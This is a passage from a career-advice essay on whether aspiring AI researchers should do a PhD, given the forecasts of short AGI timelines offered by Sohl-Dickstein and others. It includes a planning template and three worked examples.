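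Sohl-Dickstein first gave the talk in August 2025, then repeated it at a machine learning conference in April 2026 and at Stanford in June. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), an abridged Chinese transcript of the Stanford version, reports that the talk spread on social media in the autumn.

He warns mainly about slow projects. In 2025 he described a researcher who works extremely hard for two years on something she could have done in three days if she had waited two years to start. By June 2026 the three days of work had become a single prompt to the latest model. He recommends ambitious, narrowly aimed projects with enough collaborators to finish fast. He admits that this discourages open-ended exploration, and calls that "horrifying".

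He also thinks playing safe no longer makes sense, because if AI may disrupt every career, a cautious choice gives up some of the reward without removing much of the risk. The argument is persuasive for tenure and salaries but less so for skills, because a student who can both run experiments and judge them is better off in most futures than one who can do neither.

Sohl-Dickstein's forecasts have held up well so far and, if anything, have been too slow. In 2025 he extended METR's trend and expected AI to manage a full day's work, with a 50% success rate, in early 2027. METR's measure had already passed that length by the spring of 2026. But this covers only one trend over less than a year, and doesn't show that AGI will arrive on his schedule, which he summed up on a slide as "2-5 years to contribute".

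The student's plan to finish a PhD in two years is compatible with expecting AGI in three, especially if the thesis produces something useful along the way. The postdoc and faculty job don't fit that forecast unless "three years" was a median. In that case, the student thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI takes longer, and a plan for that possibility may be well worth having. The student would then need to explain what the next two years would achieve if AGI did arrive in three years.

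In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola, whose lab is at MIT, gives ten answers to anxious students without offering a later date for AGI. When a student worries that AI will do this year's work better next year, he replies that next year's AI may depend on this year's work. To someone developing methods of cancer diagnosis who has heard that AI will cure cancer in N years, he says that many lives would be lost in those N years, and that N could turn out to be ten times as large. He credits Sohl-Dickstein with a similar argument, that people who expect AGI soon should look for impact in the short term, so the two largely agree on timing.

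Some students fear that a five-year project will stop making sense. Isola answers that a PhD student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, so if the frontier moves, she can move with it. That addresses the risk of an obsolete topic, but it doesn't help if the deadline for her skill comes in year four.

Jonathan Chu responded to Sohl-Dickstein's warning in Times Higher Education in November, and he too did not challenge the dates. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, argues that doctorates prepare people to produce, apply and curate knowledge over a lifetime, not just to write code or solve set problems. If nobody did PhDs, people would fall further behind the research frontier. They might still be "in the loop" with AI, but they couldn't correct its mistakes. This is a strong reason for a society to keep training experts, but a weaker one for one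 more person to start a PhD in 2027, because she could finish too late to influence the decisions she cares about even if society badly needs experts.

The three differ most on the value of expertise. Isola expects people to want humans who deeply understand each part of what AI does, perhaps even more so once AI is smarter than humans. He also thinks becoming an expert will take almost as many hours as it used to. If he is right about the hours, short timelines weigh especially against long training, because people would have less time to complete about the same amount of it. His case for the PhD then depends on experts still mattering after AGI arrives. Sohl-Dickstein expects enormous demand for the best people for a while, because AI will let them do so much more, and then hardly any. Nobody has evidence yet about that second stage.

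They agree more closely on what a student should learn now. By June 2026 Sohl-Dickstein rarely wrote or even read code, but he still wanted graduate students to understand what their code does and to question every result. He told them to get criticism from AI but never a first draft, because writing is how people find out what they think. *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) gives the same advice. Julian Togelius was choosing a handful of people from several hundred applicants for a new lab, and he warns them about "understanding debt", which is when agents have done so much of the work that a researcher no longer follows it well enough to direct them. He will probably never publish some of his own half-finished projects for this reason.

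Togelius adds that an agent can now turn a prompt into a solid, boring paper that would once have been a respectable first publication. He expects supervisors to spend less time on technical skills and more on helping students develop taste and their own style, much as art schools do. That change would make the PhD better training for research leads. But if agents can write such papers, a publication would be weaker evidence of ability, so applicants will probably depend even more on people who have watched them work.

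### Writing the plan down

Since nobody can settle these questions before choosing, a learner needs a plan that she can correct. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) asks people whether they are acting in line with their best-guess timelines, and whether they should aim for work that pays off sooner. It helps to answer on paper, because a year later most people misremember what they expected. A student might write this in December 2026:

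- Forecast: a 25% chance that AI does all AI research by the end of 2028, and 50% by early 2031.
- Plan: start a PhD in September 2027 and have a result that somebody else uses by September 2028.
- Reasons to change: my median falls to less than two and a half years away; my supervisor stops meeting me; a strong safety team offers me a job.
- Next review: 1 September 2027, then every six months.

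The threshold of two and a half years comes from the earlier comparison of a quick plan and a slow one, and assumes that the training would make her about three times as useful as an engineer. If she expects it to make her only one and a half times as useful, the threshold should be five or six years, and her forecast is already shorter than that.

The student should choose evidence that the rival forecasts disagree about. At the end of their debate, as Patel reports, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, who expects a much longer wait, predicted that by then AI would beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A laundry robot in 2027, though impressive, would therefore be no reason to abandon Erdil's forecast. She would learn more if METR's researchers started to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or if OpenAI built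 its automated researcher on schedule, because both would bear directly on the skill she is spending five years on.

Between reviews she can ignore most news about timelines, except in the days before a step that is hard to undo, such as accepting a PhD place or resigning from a job.

She should also test whether the work suits her before she commits to years of it, and a final-year thesis or a few months as a research assistant is a reasonable way to do that. Enjoying a master's thesis is only partial evidence, as the German student points out, because a PhD lasts longer and usually comes with a different topic and supervisor. A good test includes the unpleasant part of research, such as spending weeks on a question that may have no answer.

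The next step should produce something useful within a year, even if the whole plan takes five. In a talk for the Hoover Institution, Todd describes a career as a series of next steps, each of which does a bit of good and teaches people what fits them. Sohl-Dickstein's questions about research projects work well for choosing the next step. He asks how soon he will see a first sign that the idea is any good, how much of the effort he could reuse if it fails, and how many other people are already working on it. He takes it as a bad sign if everyone he tells about a project immediately agrees that it is a good idea, because about ten other people have probably started on it.

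Researchers should keep developing both skills, whichever one their route mainly builds. A PhD student can run part of every project on a current leading model. An engineer can use an exercise that Gleave and colleagues recommend to PhD students: keep a list of research ideas, write up the best ones in a page or two, then ask safety researchers whether each project would help and other ML researchers whether it would work.

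Todd's May 2026 advice for 80,000 Hours fits this approach. He sets out scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says that not everyone has to bet on the earliest. He describes how people can move into work on AI risk over a period of months by doing some essential reading and an introductory course, choosing a path, talking to people at organisations they want to join, applying for jobs, and producing one piece of real work to show employers. He thinks people without a background in AI can get into policy, communications or operations within a couple of months. Someone with short timelines and no taste for research should seriously consider those roles before spending a year on either kind of technical skill.

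### Common mistakes

A researcher's plans can contradict their beliefs about timelines in two ways. Sohl-Dickstein's student expected AGI soon but planned as if it would never come. Others give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 but drop out of a good programme as if it were certain. In both cases, the person can't say what their plan would achieve in the scenario they consider most likely, or in the next most likely one.

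Endless preparation is hard to notice because each extra course looks sensible. One sign is that the learner postpones her first useful result at every review. If she planned in January to share a small experiment by June, and in June decides that she needs more mathematics first, she should share the experiment anyway. The portfolio project Todd recommends helps to end this pattern as well as to attract employers, because it has to produce work that an employer can look at.

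People who chase each new tool are always busy but have trouble naming anything they found out in the past six months. In *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick*, Fore (2026) reports that Jeff Dean advises students to skim ten papers instead of reading one in detail, so that they know what is possible and can connect ideas. Skimming takes little time and lets them keep up without mastering everything. Dean also recommends problems with a five-year horizon, which is a poor fit for someone who shares Sohl-Dickstein's timelines. Sohl-Dickstein tells researchers to force themselves to use AI tools, however awkward they are. A workable compromise is to use one set of tools every day and switch when another allows an experiment that the old set couldn't do.

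Someone has moved into urgent work too early if they can't describe what they would do in their first month, or if their mentor spends more time helping them than they save the team. Todd suggests asking people at the organisation how someone with your skills could help, and what you should do in the next three months to become the best candidate. If several of them give the same answer, that is what to learn next. If they say to apply now, you have been preparing for too long.

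### Three people

The first example is a computer science student who graduates in June 2027, codes well and has never done research. She should apply for PhDs this month. Reference letters take the longest, but one commenter on the post about applications completed theirs to ML programmes in two weeks and got an offer. She should also apply for fellowships and engineering jobs, and use her final-year project to reproduce a result on a current model and then test an idea of her own.

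By the summer she will be comparing actual offers and will know whether she liked the project. 80,000 Hours thinks a place on a top-10 machine learning PhD would put someone on track to become a research lead. If the supervisor is good and interested in safety, she should probably take such a place unless her median deadline is only two or three years away. If the only PhD on offer comes with a distant supervisor and a fixed project, she should take a job or a fellowship and apply again. Either way, she will review her choice in September 2028. If she leaves the PhD then, she will have spent one year on it and learned to run experiments in that time.

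A neuroscientist in the third year of her PhD, with two years to go, already has much of the skill that takes longest to learn but lacks the one that takes six to twelve months. Sohl-Dickstein told an audience that included neuroscientists to use their ability to study thinking systems on AI models, which researchers can inspect much more fully than a brain. She could spend three months applying one of her own methods to an open model. If it goes well, she can ask her adviser to let her include the work as a thesis chapter.

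If her median deadline is March 2031 and the chance of it arriving is the same each year, there is about a 28% chance that it comes before she finishes. If she did nothing about AI in those two years, the degree would have to make her later work about 1.4 times as valuable to be worth finishing. If half of her research were on AI models, 1.2 times would be enough. A doctorate could easily add that much in government or a university, where employers care about credentials, but it may not at a safety organisation, where employers mostly care about what applicants can do. She should therefore stay while she looks, and leave if a good job or fellowship comes up. If she left because a forecast changed, with nowhere to go, she would lose her mentor and her income and gain very little time.

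Students in other sciences are hearing simpler advice. Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue between the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich, discusses the claim that AI has solved mathematics and that PhD students should get out now. Kontorovich thinks people will still be paid to do mathematics. If he is right, a student who loves the subject has a reason to stay. A student who wants to influence AI still has to ask whether her thesis, or the skill she gains from writing it, will reach decision-makers in time.

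The third person has been an ML engineer for five years at a company that doesn't work on safety. He already has the programming experience that contributor jobs need, so more study would be a mistake for him. AI now writes much of the code he used to write, and his advantage is spotting when an experiment has gone wrong. He has had little practice at deciding which experiments are worth running.

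He should apply to safety teams now and ask at the interview who chooses the projects. Once on a team, he could spend half a day a week on his own research proposals and try to get one approved within a year. If by December 2027 he has only carried out other people's plans, he could look for a team that gives him more say, or apply for a PhD starting in September 2028. The PhD would take five years, until 2033, and pay a fraction of his present salary. He should change teams if his median timeline is still 2031 in December 2027, but the PhD is probably the better choice if his median has moved to 2040 and he has found a supervisor he wants to work with.
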